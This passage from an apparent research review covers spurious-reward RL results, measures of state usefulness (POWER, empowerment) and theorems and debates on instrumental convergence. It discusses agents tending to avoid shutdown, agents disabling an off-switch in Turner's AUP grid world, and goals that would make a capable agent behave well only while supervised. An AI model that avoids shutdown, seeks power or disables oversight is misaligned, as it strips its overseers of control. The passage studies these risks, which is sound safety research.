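Chen, Li and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in a similar setup and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, which is the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found.

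They also calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping couldn't provide a meaningful signal. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while a small bias can add up. Over n updates, random noise grows in proportion to √n and a steady bias in proportion to n. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore catch up with it after about 17², or roughly 300, updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs had about 2,400.

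The real bias could be much smaller than that, and it might not always be in the same direction. So the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the training runs without clipping are stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues found that the model became more predictable as it trained with clipping, whereas without clipping its answers usually became more varied and scores could still rise. If scores can rise in both cases, reinforcing the answers a model already favors isn't the only way random rewards can help.

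Their results also weaken the case that gains from random rewards are specific to one family of models. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its updates became extremely large and its performance collapsed. With clipping, the same model also improved and did not collapse.

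Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains, but they also say that both the Llama model this model came from and the model it imitated show contamination on MATH-500. Their better argument is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, improved less. This suggests that contamination isn't sufficient for a gain, but it doesn't show that an uncontaminated model would get one.

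### What the misalignment model explains

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. Their model starts with a group of G answers, of which n are correct. With true rewards, the correct answers together receive a push of

n(G − n)/G,

measured as their total reward above the group's average. Random rewards give some of that push to wrong answers instead. The "damage" is the difference between the ideal push and the actual one.

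But Chen and colleagues' own formula gives the expected damage as n(G − n)/G as well. This is exactly the ideal push, so on average nothing remains. For groups of 16 answers, the numbers are:

| Correct answers | Ideal push | Expected damage | Expected push that remains | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
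| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

A model that gets 15 of its 16 answers right suffers less damage than one that gets 8 right, but only because it had less to gain. The formula is symmetric, so a model that gets just one right suffers as little damage as the one that gets 15 right, and the formula by itself gives a strong model no advantage over a weak one.

Chen and colleagues also separate the damage done when correct answers miss a reward from the damage done when wrong answers receive one. When most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from the first type and less from the second. This distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but the total push is still zero. The theory can therefore explain why training is smoother for a model that is nearly always right, but not why the model improves.

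Chen and colleagues' experiments support a link between a model's strength and its improvement under random rewards. When they trained on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, while the distilled Llama and a larger model, QwQ-32B, improved steadily in the early stages. This link has not yet been explained.

Gupta and Joshi likewise consider the dispute unresolved, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so there is little evidence from other models. The best-supported explanation is that GRPO is somewhat biased towards common behaviour, that this particular model had useful habits and memorized solutions that training could strengthen, and that an unsuitable prompt left plenty of room for improvement. How much each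 contributed is unknown.

### Strengthening what is already there

These explanations all differ from the ones that apply to games. In the corridor, the hard part is reaching the reward at all. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, didn't need to discover anything to improve, because before training it already solved nearly half of the MATH-500 problems and used code in 65 per cent of its answers.

A novelty bonus helps by making an agent do things it rarely does, whereas the clipping bias works against rare behaviour, such as choosing the token whose probability can hardly rise above 0.024. If a model needed a method that it used once in a million answers, this bias would make the method even harder to find.

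Strengthening a model's most common answer helps only when that answer tends to be right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is correct 60 per cent of the time on seven out of ten questions and 20 per cent of the time on the other three. Its average score is 48 per cent. If it always gave its most common answer to each question, it would score 70 per cent. The same change would lower its score on a test where more than two-thirds of the questions were of the second kind.

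In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute several surprising results of this kind to model-task alignment, meaning how well the pretrained model can already do the task. They include reports that training on a single question can match training on a whole dataset, and that rewards don't need to be very accurate. Such results are a poor guide to tasks the model can't yet do.

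*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that small random changes to a large pretrained model's weights often make it better at a particular task, which suggests that many better models lie nearby. The method finds them by testing the altered models on the task and keeping those with the best scores. Task information enters only through this selection, since the changes themselves are random. Coin-flip training has no selection step, so an abundance of better models nearby doesn't explain how it would reach one.

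Random rewards can still be useful as a control. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including them whenever researchers test a new training method. True rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than coin-flip rewards did.

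## What the gains show about environments: states that are useful for many goals

Rewards assigned by coin flip improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B because of what the model had already learned. In games, the environment may explain the gains instead. The key in Montezuma's Revenge opens a door whatever the player wants on the other side, so an objective that leads an agent to the key will help with many tasks even if it contains no information about them.

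An environment has instrumental structure if some of its states, or some abilities an agent can gain in it, help with many different goals. If a random objective speeds up learning, the environment may have this structure, but that conclusion depends on how we measure usefulness and on what else could have caused the speedup.

### Three measures of usefulness

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent stays permanently. The right door leads to a hub, from which the agent can enter one of three rooms and stay there. Only the four rooms give rewards. Each room's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent receives it at every step it spends in that room. The agent knows all four rewards before it chooses a door.

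Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best room lies to the right with probability 3/4. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so an agent that goes right can expect 3/4 per step in the best of its three rooms, and an agent that goes left can expect 1/2 in its only room.

The hub is a bottleneck, a state that many routes have to cross. A simple way to score a state s is

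B(s) = share of goals that the agent can't reach from the start without passing through s.

The hub scores 3/4 because three of the four rooms lie behind it. If someone opened a second passage to those rooms, the hub's score would drop to zero, even though it would still lead to the same places. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, whose algorithm finds bottlenecks and steers agents towards them.

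Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, the average value an optimal agent can obtain from a state over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front rescales the result to the size of a single reward. In the hub, V*(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the best of the three rewards, so POWER is 3/4 for any γ. In the left room, POWER is 1/2.

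Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't use rewards at all. Aubret and colleagues describe its origin in a question about living things: is there some quantity an organism could pursue from moment to moment that would help it survive? Their examples include money and social status, which widen the range of things a person can do. For n steps, the definition is

Empowerment(s) = max I(actions over n steps; state after n steps),

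where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If actions have certain results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. In bits, the hub has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and the left room has log₂ 1, which is 0.

### When POWER and empowerment disagree

All three measures favour the hub here, but empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up, whereas POWER also depends on the rewards it can collect on the way. Suppose an agent spends one step in one of two side rooms and then settles in one of two final rooms. Each side room leads to a different final room in the locked version of the building, and to both final rooms in the open version. Every room has an independent reward, again uniform between 0 and 1.

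Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit in both versions, because after any number of steps the agent could be in either of two places. POWER is higher in the open version, at about 0.67 compared with 0.62 in the locked version when γ = 0.5, because an agent in the open building can choose the better side room and the better final room separately. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER. They also describe an environment in which empowerment has one value when the number of steps is odd and another when it is even, so it never converges. They accept that measuring information about the agent's whole path, instead of its last state, might fix empowerment in these cases.

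### Why most reward functions favour the right-hand door

Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The 0.9 is in the left room in 6 of these and in a room on the right in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. It compares two sets of places where an agent could settle, neither of which shares states with the agent's remaining options. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the example, swapping the left room with any room on the right is enough. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states make it best to settle in the larger set as in the smaller one.

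This version of the theorem assumes the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Another version covers agents that discount future rewards, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The two doors don't meet that condition, because the rooms on the right are one step further away. An agent that discounts should go right only if γ times the best reward on the right exceeds the reward on the left, which happens with probability 0.75γ. This is 74 per cent for γ = 0.99 and 45 per cent for γ = 0.6, so a very impatient agent is more likely to go left.

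The best-known application concerns shutdown. If a designer represents shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, and staying active gives the agent access to several states where it could settle, then most ways of rearranging a reward function's values across states favour staying active. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, using the game's dynamics but not its score. Being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while avoiding the ghosts keeps thousands of outcomes within reach.

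A state with more POWER isn't always a better destination. Suppose one road leads straight to a junction with two exits, while a longer road passes a third exit before reaching the same junction. The longer road reaches three exits, so with γ close to 1 its POWER is 3/4, compared with 2/3 at the junction. But it's worth taking only if the third exit is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that the theorem isn't true by definition.

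### Agents that aren't optimal

The theorem is about optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Trained agents rarely find the best policy, and this affects how useful a state is to them. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER for a limited agent, using the policy it would follow for each reward function. An agent that ignores the rewards and picks a room at random averages 1/2 behind either door. An agent that has learned to reach two of the three rooms on the right, and picks the better one for each reward function, averages 2/3 from the hub. If it can reach all three, it averages 3/4. Exploration can thus make a hub more useful to an agent without changing the environment.

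Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing its inputs, for example by swapping two rewards, can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If n swaps can each turn a choice of the smaller set into a choice of the larger one, and the resulting arrangements of rewards are all different, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. In the two-door example there are three such swaps, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left.

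Their result also covers an agent that walks to one of the four rooms at random. Three of the rooms are on the right, so the agent ends up there three times out of four, even though it prefers none of them. A tendency to go where there are more outcomes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent values having options.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge by imagining rewards for the items an agent holds at the end of an episode. DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the value of a sword in another room can't affect its behavior. An algorithm that explores well enough to learn about the sword can be retargeted. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason. A novelty bonus that gets an agent out of the first room would also make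 it more retargetable.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how training affects these tendencies. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that, after training, faces a choice between shutdown and continuing. Suppose the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for another state that the agent can keep revisiting. This changes none of the rewards the agent received in training, so those rewards fit the original goal and the swapped one equally well. With a high enough discount factor, however, the swap makes it better to avoid shutdown, because the agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. To predict from this that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, they assume that it has an internal goal and that training selects this goal at random from those that fit the training rewards.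 The selection may not be random for neural networks, since training favours some kinds of solution over others.

### From faster learning to instrumental structure

The argument that the gains reveal instrumental structure has three premises:

1. Agents that also train on an objective with no task information often learn a task faster.
2. Such an objective doesn't point towards any particular task, so whatever it gives the agent must help with many tasks.
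3. Only states and abilities that the environment makes useful for many goals can help with many tasks.
4. Therefore, environments where these objectives speed up learning have instrumental structure.

Premise 1 is true for some algorithms and some tasks. Premise 2 is reasonable if an experiment averages over many tasks. But most of the game experiments used one reward function per game, and a gain on that reward may show only that novelty matches what the game's designer chose to reward.

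Premise 3 is false. A counterexample is an environment with 20 rooms that all open off the starting point, where one room contains a reward and the agent has time to visit one room per episode. Entering one room never helps the agent reach another. Finding the reward takes 20 episodes on average if the agent picks rooms at random, but 10.5 if it avoids rooms it has already visited. A novelty bonus could produce this gain just by steering the agent toward unvisited rooms.

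The gain in the corridor of 20 states is far larger, from about a million episodes to at most 15. Although each state is a bottleneck on the way to the later ones, moving along the corridor doesn't give an agent more choice. After four steps, it can be in any of five positions whether it started from the first state or the tenth, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits in both. The size of a gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the states differ in usefulness.

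Better features can also speed up learning without hubs or keys. Initial Feature Regularization raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge just by keeping some of a network's outputs near their starting values. Other random predictions do depend on the environment's dynamics, through the successor matrix, but the smooth patterns they pick out exist even in a plain chain of four states.

The language-model results are the clearest evidence that a gain doesn't always reveal a property of the environment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Llama models trained on the same questions with the same coin-flip rewards, but only the Qwen model improved much. If the gain had come from a property of the questions, the Llama models should have improved too.

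An environment can have instrumental structure even if an objective with no task information produces no gain there. Every agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge encounters keys and doors, but Random Latent Exploration scored almost nothing in the game, far less than RND.

Random reward functions can provide more direct evidence when researchers use them to measure an agent's abilities. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) rewarded agents for completing a task but penalised them for changing their ability to pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. In small grid worlds, this penalty led agents to avoid damaging side effects while still completing the task, even when the auxiliary functions were random. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules govern a grid of cells. Random functions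 contain no information about which side effects the designer would dislike, so their success is hard to explain unless an action that ruins the agent's chances at one goal tends to ruin its chances at many others.

### An experiment with hubs

The studies of random rewards compared objectives within a fixed set of environments, so they can't show how the gain depends on the environment's structure. A better experiment would vary the hubs and keep the number of states fixed.

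Consider an environment with 16 rooms behind four doors, where each task places a reward in one room chosen at random. Counting the start and the four spaces behind the doors, there are 21 states, and every room is two steps from the start. Only the number of rooms behind each door varies. In the table, random search picks a door at random and then a room behind it at random, with equal probabilities at each step, while systematic search never enters the same room twice. POWER is calculated with each room's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

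| Rooms behind the four doors | Highest and lowest POWER behind a door | Episodes for random search | Episodes for systematic search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 16 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 10 | 0.91 and 0.67 | 28 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 13 | 0.93 and 0.50 | 43 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

When all the doors are equally useful, systematic search is still 1.9 times as fast. This part of the gain comes from coverage, so it isn't evidence of a hub. The increase from 1.9 to 5.1 is what we'd expect if hubs matter.

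However, the increase could have another cause. Random search rarely reaches any particular room behind the crowded door, so the gain might grow just because most rooms have become hard to find. To test this, replace the doors with 52 buttons that each lead straight to a room. Three of the rooms have 13 buttons each, and the other 13 rooms have one each. An agent that presses buttons at random reaches every room exactly as often as in the bottom row of the table, so it again needs 43 episodes. But now there's no hub to return to. An agent that tries each button once needs about 22 episodes, and the ratio falls back to 1.9. (Four unused states would keep the total at 21.)

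These numbers describe idealised agents. The actual experiment would train PPO in each layout with and without a random reward function, over many placements of the task reward. Another group of agents would get random prediction targets and no intrinsic reward, to measure the effect of better features. A separate group would learn from data recorded by the exploring agents, to show how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from having practised the route. All networks would start from random weights, so there would be no previously learned behaviour to amplify.

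If hubs account for the gain, the advantage of random rewards should grow down the table and shrink again with the buttons. An equal advantage in every layout would favour one of the other explanations. But PPO might fail to exploit the hub even when systematic search could, in which case an equal advantage would reflect PPO's limits more than the role of hubs.

### What "most goals" assumes

How useful a state is depends on which goals we count. Suppose the reward in the left room is uniform between 0.8 and 1, and the other rooms' rewards are unchanged. The left room's POWER is now 0.9, above the hub's 3/4, and it's the best room about 74 per cent of the time. The hub still has higher empowerment, at 1.58 bits compared with 0 for the left room.

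Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, so their theorem counts rearrangements. For every distribution that favours the left, swapping labels produces one that favours the right. But treating all rearrangements as equally important is also an assumption. The no-free-lunch theorems rely on a similar symmetry, although they rearrange values among policies rather than rewards among states. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements are more likely than others.

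The count also depends on how we divide the environment into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most rearrangements would now favour entering Dreamland. In the two-door example, dividing the left room into four rooms with independent rewards gives the left door a 4/7 probability of being the better choice.

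Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, we can predict little about what they'll do from the number of states. Someone could reply that dividing a room changes nothing, because similar states should have similar rewards. That seems right, but it requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, which is information about its goals. Thorstad's objection applies less to the proposed experiment, where the researcher decides what the rooms are and draws the rewards independently.

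*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. The earlier theorems assume particular kinds of goals and environments, such as an agent that adds up discounted rewards for the states it visits. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, allows any ranking of the final outcomes, and represents ignorance of an agent's goals with a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. Under these assumptions, power helps with most goals in a precise sense, but Tarsney proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options.

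For example, an agent might choose between a safe door that leads to two rooms and a risky door that leads to five rooms half the time and one room the other half. If each room has a 10 per cent chance of being satisfactory, the risky door gives the agent a 25 per cent chance of finding a satisfactory room, compared with 19 per cent for the safe door. If each room has a 90 per cent chance, the safe door is better, by 99 to 95 per cent. Even though each case treats all the rooms alike, we can't say which door gives more power without knowing how demanding the agent is. Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

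### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the instrumental convergence thesis: some things, such as staying alive and gaining resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become one, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Whether it's rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives.

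Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision between two acts, it's equally likely to prefer either, however we describe them. With three or more acts, it's somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the effect can be small.

A stronger tendency appears when decisions come in sequence. Suppose the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. It will probably wait, because today's prize is only one of many it might want most. This agrees with the two-door example. Gallow also finds that in many decisions the agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't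 require an agent to preserve its goals.)

But a preference for having more choices later differs from a preference for survival or resources. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play.

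One reply is that resources are useful because they put the agent in a better position to act later, which Gallow's single decisions leave out. The sequential cases do allow for this. In those cases, Gallow notes that plans involving power are more numerous, which makes them more likely, but also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely. Gallow doesn't know which effect would be larger in a realistic case. Sharadin raises a separate problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means for something to help, or promote, a goal.

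Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The claims differ because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use money for many projects but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare.

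Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They concern agents that avoid shutdown, and it takes further argument to show that such agents would disempower humanity. Also, showing that most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown doesn't show that the agent could easily have had those values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street would rob her if the values they place on helping and robbing were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber. Adding more ways to harm her increases the number of rearrangements that favour harm without making harm more likely.

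This objection is strong when training has covered the choice, but weaker for choices that never came up in training, because there Krakovna and Kramar's swap produces a different goal that fits the training rewards equally well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the bolder claim that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, since a capable agent with such goals would behave well while supervised. Thorstad replies to such worries that language models already show considerable moral understanding. Turner's dissertation answers a similar point by separating knowledge from motivation, since an agent may know what its designers wanted and still aim at something else.

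Thorstad's distinction also limits what the hub experiment could show. If random rewards helped more in buildings with a busy door, that would be evidence that the door is useful for many tasks. We'd have to give agents a task on the other side of the building and see which way they went to learn whether they come to seek the door for its own sake.

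## Whether such objectives push agents toward general resources

A general resource is anything an agent can hold or control that widens the range of goals it can reach, such as a key, a tool or continued operation. An agent can learn to use such a resource without seeking it for its own sake, just as it can learn to use a busy door. Some task-agnostic objectives reward agents for gaining these resources, some do so only for a while, and others never do.

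### What each objective favours

In the building from earlier, the left door leads to one room and the right door leads to a hub with three rooms. The table shows what a patient agent would do if it had to choose a door and its only reward came from the objective.

| Objective | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Random rewards that the agent can't see or learn | No preference |
| Random rewards that the agent can see | Right for 75% of draws |
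| Random potentials | No preference |
| Novelty or state entropy | Right in about three of four episodes |
| Empowerment | Always right |
| Random prediction targets | No preference |

If every room gets a new random reward each episode and the agent can't see it, all the rooms have the same expected reward, so a door that leads to more rooms is no better than one that leads to fewer. The same is true if the reward is white noise with a mean of zero.

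If an agent can see its rewards, survival can be the best choice in most episodes even when the rewards don't favor it on average. Suppose an agent can either stay in one of three rooms or switch itself off, which gives a reward of zero forever. Each room's reward averages zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. An agent that can't see the rewards has no reason to avoid switching itself off. An agent that can see them should switch itself off only if all three are negative, which happens one time in eight.

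Random Latent Exploration shows the agent its reward function in this way, but its rewards come from shared features, so they wouldn't be independent and the figure would differ. A hidden reward function has a similar effect if it stays fixed, because the agent can learn it.

Random potentials don't push agents towards survival, provided the potential is zero when an episode ends. If it isn't, the agent gains by ending the episode early when the final state has a positive potential and by prolonging it when the final state has a negative one. These cases are equally likely if the potentials are symmetric around zero, so there is still no consistent push towards survival.

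A novelty bonus favours tools only while they lead somewhere new. Suppose a pickaxe opens ten caves and the bonus for the nth visit to a cave is 1/√n. The first trip through all ten earns 10, but the hundredth earns 1. By then the agent may earn more elsewhere, even though the pickaxe is just as useful. The bonus can also favour losing a resource, because an agent that has never seen a broken pickaxe earns a bonus for breaking one.

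The push from state entropy doesn't fade like this. To visit all four rooms equally often, the agent has to go right in three of every four episodes throughout training. But the objective rewards variety, so the agent visits the single room on the left as often as each room on the right.

Only empowerment rewards control directly. An agent maximizing empowerment should go right and then, if it can, wait in the hub, because entering any room would reduce its empowerment to zero. If it can also wait outside the building, it should never go in, because it can reach all four rooms from outside but only three from the hub. An agent trained only on empowerment has no reason to use these options, as an agent with a task would.

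Random prediction targets may help the agent discover that a tool is useful for its task, but any incentive to get the tool comes from the task reward.

### Agents without a task in Crafter

These are the best policies for each objective, and trained agents often fall short of them. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined what agents actually do in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight, and need food, water and rest to stay alive. The game records achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Placing a crafting table, for example, requires enough wood. A player who dies starts again with nothing in a new random world.

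Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 or older played for up to 20 minutes, with no score and no stated goal. The researchers also trained three kinds of agents, with 13 runs of a million steps for each kind. One used NovelD, the novelty bonus based on random network distillation. Another used APT, which rewards state entropy. The third received a reward for each new achievement in an episode and smaller rewards or penalties for changes in health.

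The agents with the game-specific reward did better than both kinds of reward-free agents on most measures of exploration, and unlocked about as many achievements per episode as adults. The reward-free agents scored below adults on every measure. All the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

NovelD agents nevertheless reached about the same empowerment as the agents trained on achievements, and more than the children, without receiving any reward for control. In a game where tools lead to new situations, agents that pursue novelty seem to gain some control as well. APT agents did worse than the other trained agents on every measure, including entropy, the quantity they were supposed to maximise. We therefore can't reliably predict what training on an objective will produce from what the objective favours in theory.

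The final version of the study, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. It reports that entropy, empowerment and information gain all increased with exploration progress in both children and adults. The preprint had found no such relationship for information gain. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues interpret this as people and agents seeking new states early on and control later.

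However, the formulas could produce this pattern by themselves. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of states a player visits evenly, whereas the preprint's empowerment score is a sum over states. Suppose a player keeps finding new states, visits them all equally often, and learns to produce two different outcomes in each, which is worth 1 bit of empowerment per state:

| States visited | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
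|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 200 |
| 400 | 8.6 | 400 |
| 800 | 9.6 | 800 |

Entropy rises by less than half, while empowerment grows eightfold. The player could be seeking novelty throughout. In the preprint, empowerment also rises more steeply among players with high entropy, as one would expect from this table.

The score also rises with experience alone. Its estimates of what actions do are based on what the player has seen, and an untried action is assumed to be equally likely to lead to any state. A player who tries two actions in the same situation and finds that they have different effects therefore gains empowerment without acquiring anything. The score is a reasonable measure of how much control the player knows about, but it doesn't distinguish gaining knowledge from gaining resources.

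In Crafter, achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can bring about, and the empowerment score measures how many distinct changes the player has learned to cause, so we would also expect the two to correlate whatever motivates the player. To show a drive for control, a study would have to offer people or agents a choice between control and something else. Lidayan and colleagues mention earlier research on the game Little Alchemy that comes closer, since people preferred actions that made more actions possible later. But more possible actions could also mean more to discover, so curiosity might explain that preference too.

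Lidayan and colleagues didn't train any agents on empowerment, so their results show how novelty and control can rise together, but not what an agent would do if control were its objective.

### Agents that rebuild their world

An earlier experiment tested this in a simpler block world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave an agent 12 actions, including moving, picking up or placing a block, and destroying the block it was carrying. It had no task. For each possible action, it considered the state that would follow and did the following:

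1. Simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from that state.
2. Count the different positions in which the sequences end.
3. Take the logarithm of this number as an estimate of empowerment.

The agent then chose the action with the highest estimate. A sample of 1,000 sequences can miss positions that few sequences reach, so the method tends to favour positions the agent can reach in many ways.

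Salge and colleagues placed three types of agents in identical worlds for 1,000 turns. All of them used the same rule, but they had different physical abilities. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. An agent that could fly destroyed the blocks in its way. An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually stayed on the surface, since it couldn't get out of a hole. The positions it could reach by digging still counted towards its empowerment, so it kept the option of digging without using it.

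Earth is a resource for the climbing agent but an obstacle for the flying one. Each agent built a world that gave it more empowerment than the other agent would have had there. So even when an objective rewards control directly, agents may not all try to collect the same things.

In another test, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from most of the world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It did not plan the bridge in advance, because each step of building it increased the agent's empowerment. Salge and colleagues then let lava spread across the ground. Some agents built a small island, others dug tunnels and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the lava with dams and trenches, but none died in about 50 trials. The rule's only penalty for death was that a dead agent can't move, so only one position remains and its empowerment is log 1,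 or zero.

These agents had a perfect model of their world and didn't have to learn anything, so the experiment doesn't show that training on empowerment would produce the same behaviour. They also counted only their own possible positions. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent that could also sense the blocks around it might build a wider variety of structures. In that case, the designer's choice of what to count would partly determine what the agent acquires. Because each agent could carry only one block, the experiment also couldn't show whether it would hoard blocks.

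Building things doesn't by itself show that an agent seeks control. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes an MIT study in which AI agents given no instructions invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. One agent, Eko, spelled out its name in blocks. A staircase lets an agent climb to more places, but spelling out its name doesn't seem to have let Eko do anything it couldn't do before.

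### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Random rewards can also discourage an agent from gaining power. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary rewards, does this. The agent earns

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here R is the task reward for taking action a in state s, n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i if it took action a and then acted to maximise that reward. The penalty compares this return with the one it could get if it did nothing for one step instead of taking action a.

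Suppose the agent is outside the building and can wait there. If many random reward functions each give every room a reward between 0 and 1, the best of the four rooms averages 0.80 per step, ignoring discounting. Going right leaves three rooms, with a best reward of 0.75 on average, so the average penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.05. Going left leaves one room, so the average penalty is 0.30. AUP therefore discourages the agent from giving up options, even though the designer hasn't chosen which options matter.

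The penalty also discourages the agent from gaining options. A key to a fifth room would raise the average from 0.80 to 0.83, so the agent would incur a penalty of about 0.03 for picking it up, whereas an empowerment bonus would reward the same action.

Turner penalised gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary rewards, so that designers could still correct the agent. In one grid world, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any auxiliary reward, so a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full version left the switch alone and passed four other tests for side effects, but it needed to compare the consequences of its actions several steps ahead. A version that looked only one step ahead usually disabled the switch, because disabling it now seemed little different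 from waiting and disabling it on the next step.

In these small environments, as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough. SafeLife, a set of environments based on the Game of Life, is much harder. It has billions of possible states, and patterns can change when the agent walks past them. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells, which the task reward ignores.

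Turner used a single auxiliary reward for most SafeLife tests. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the screens the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning to maximise this reward before it began learning the task. The table compares the results with ordinary PPO.

| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
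|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Similar | 28% |
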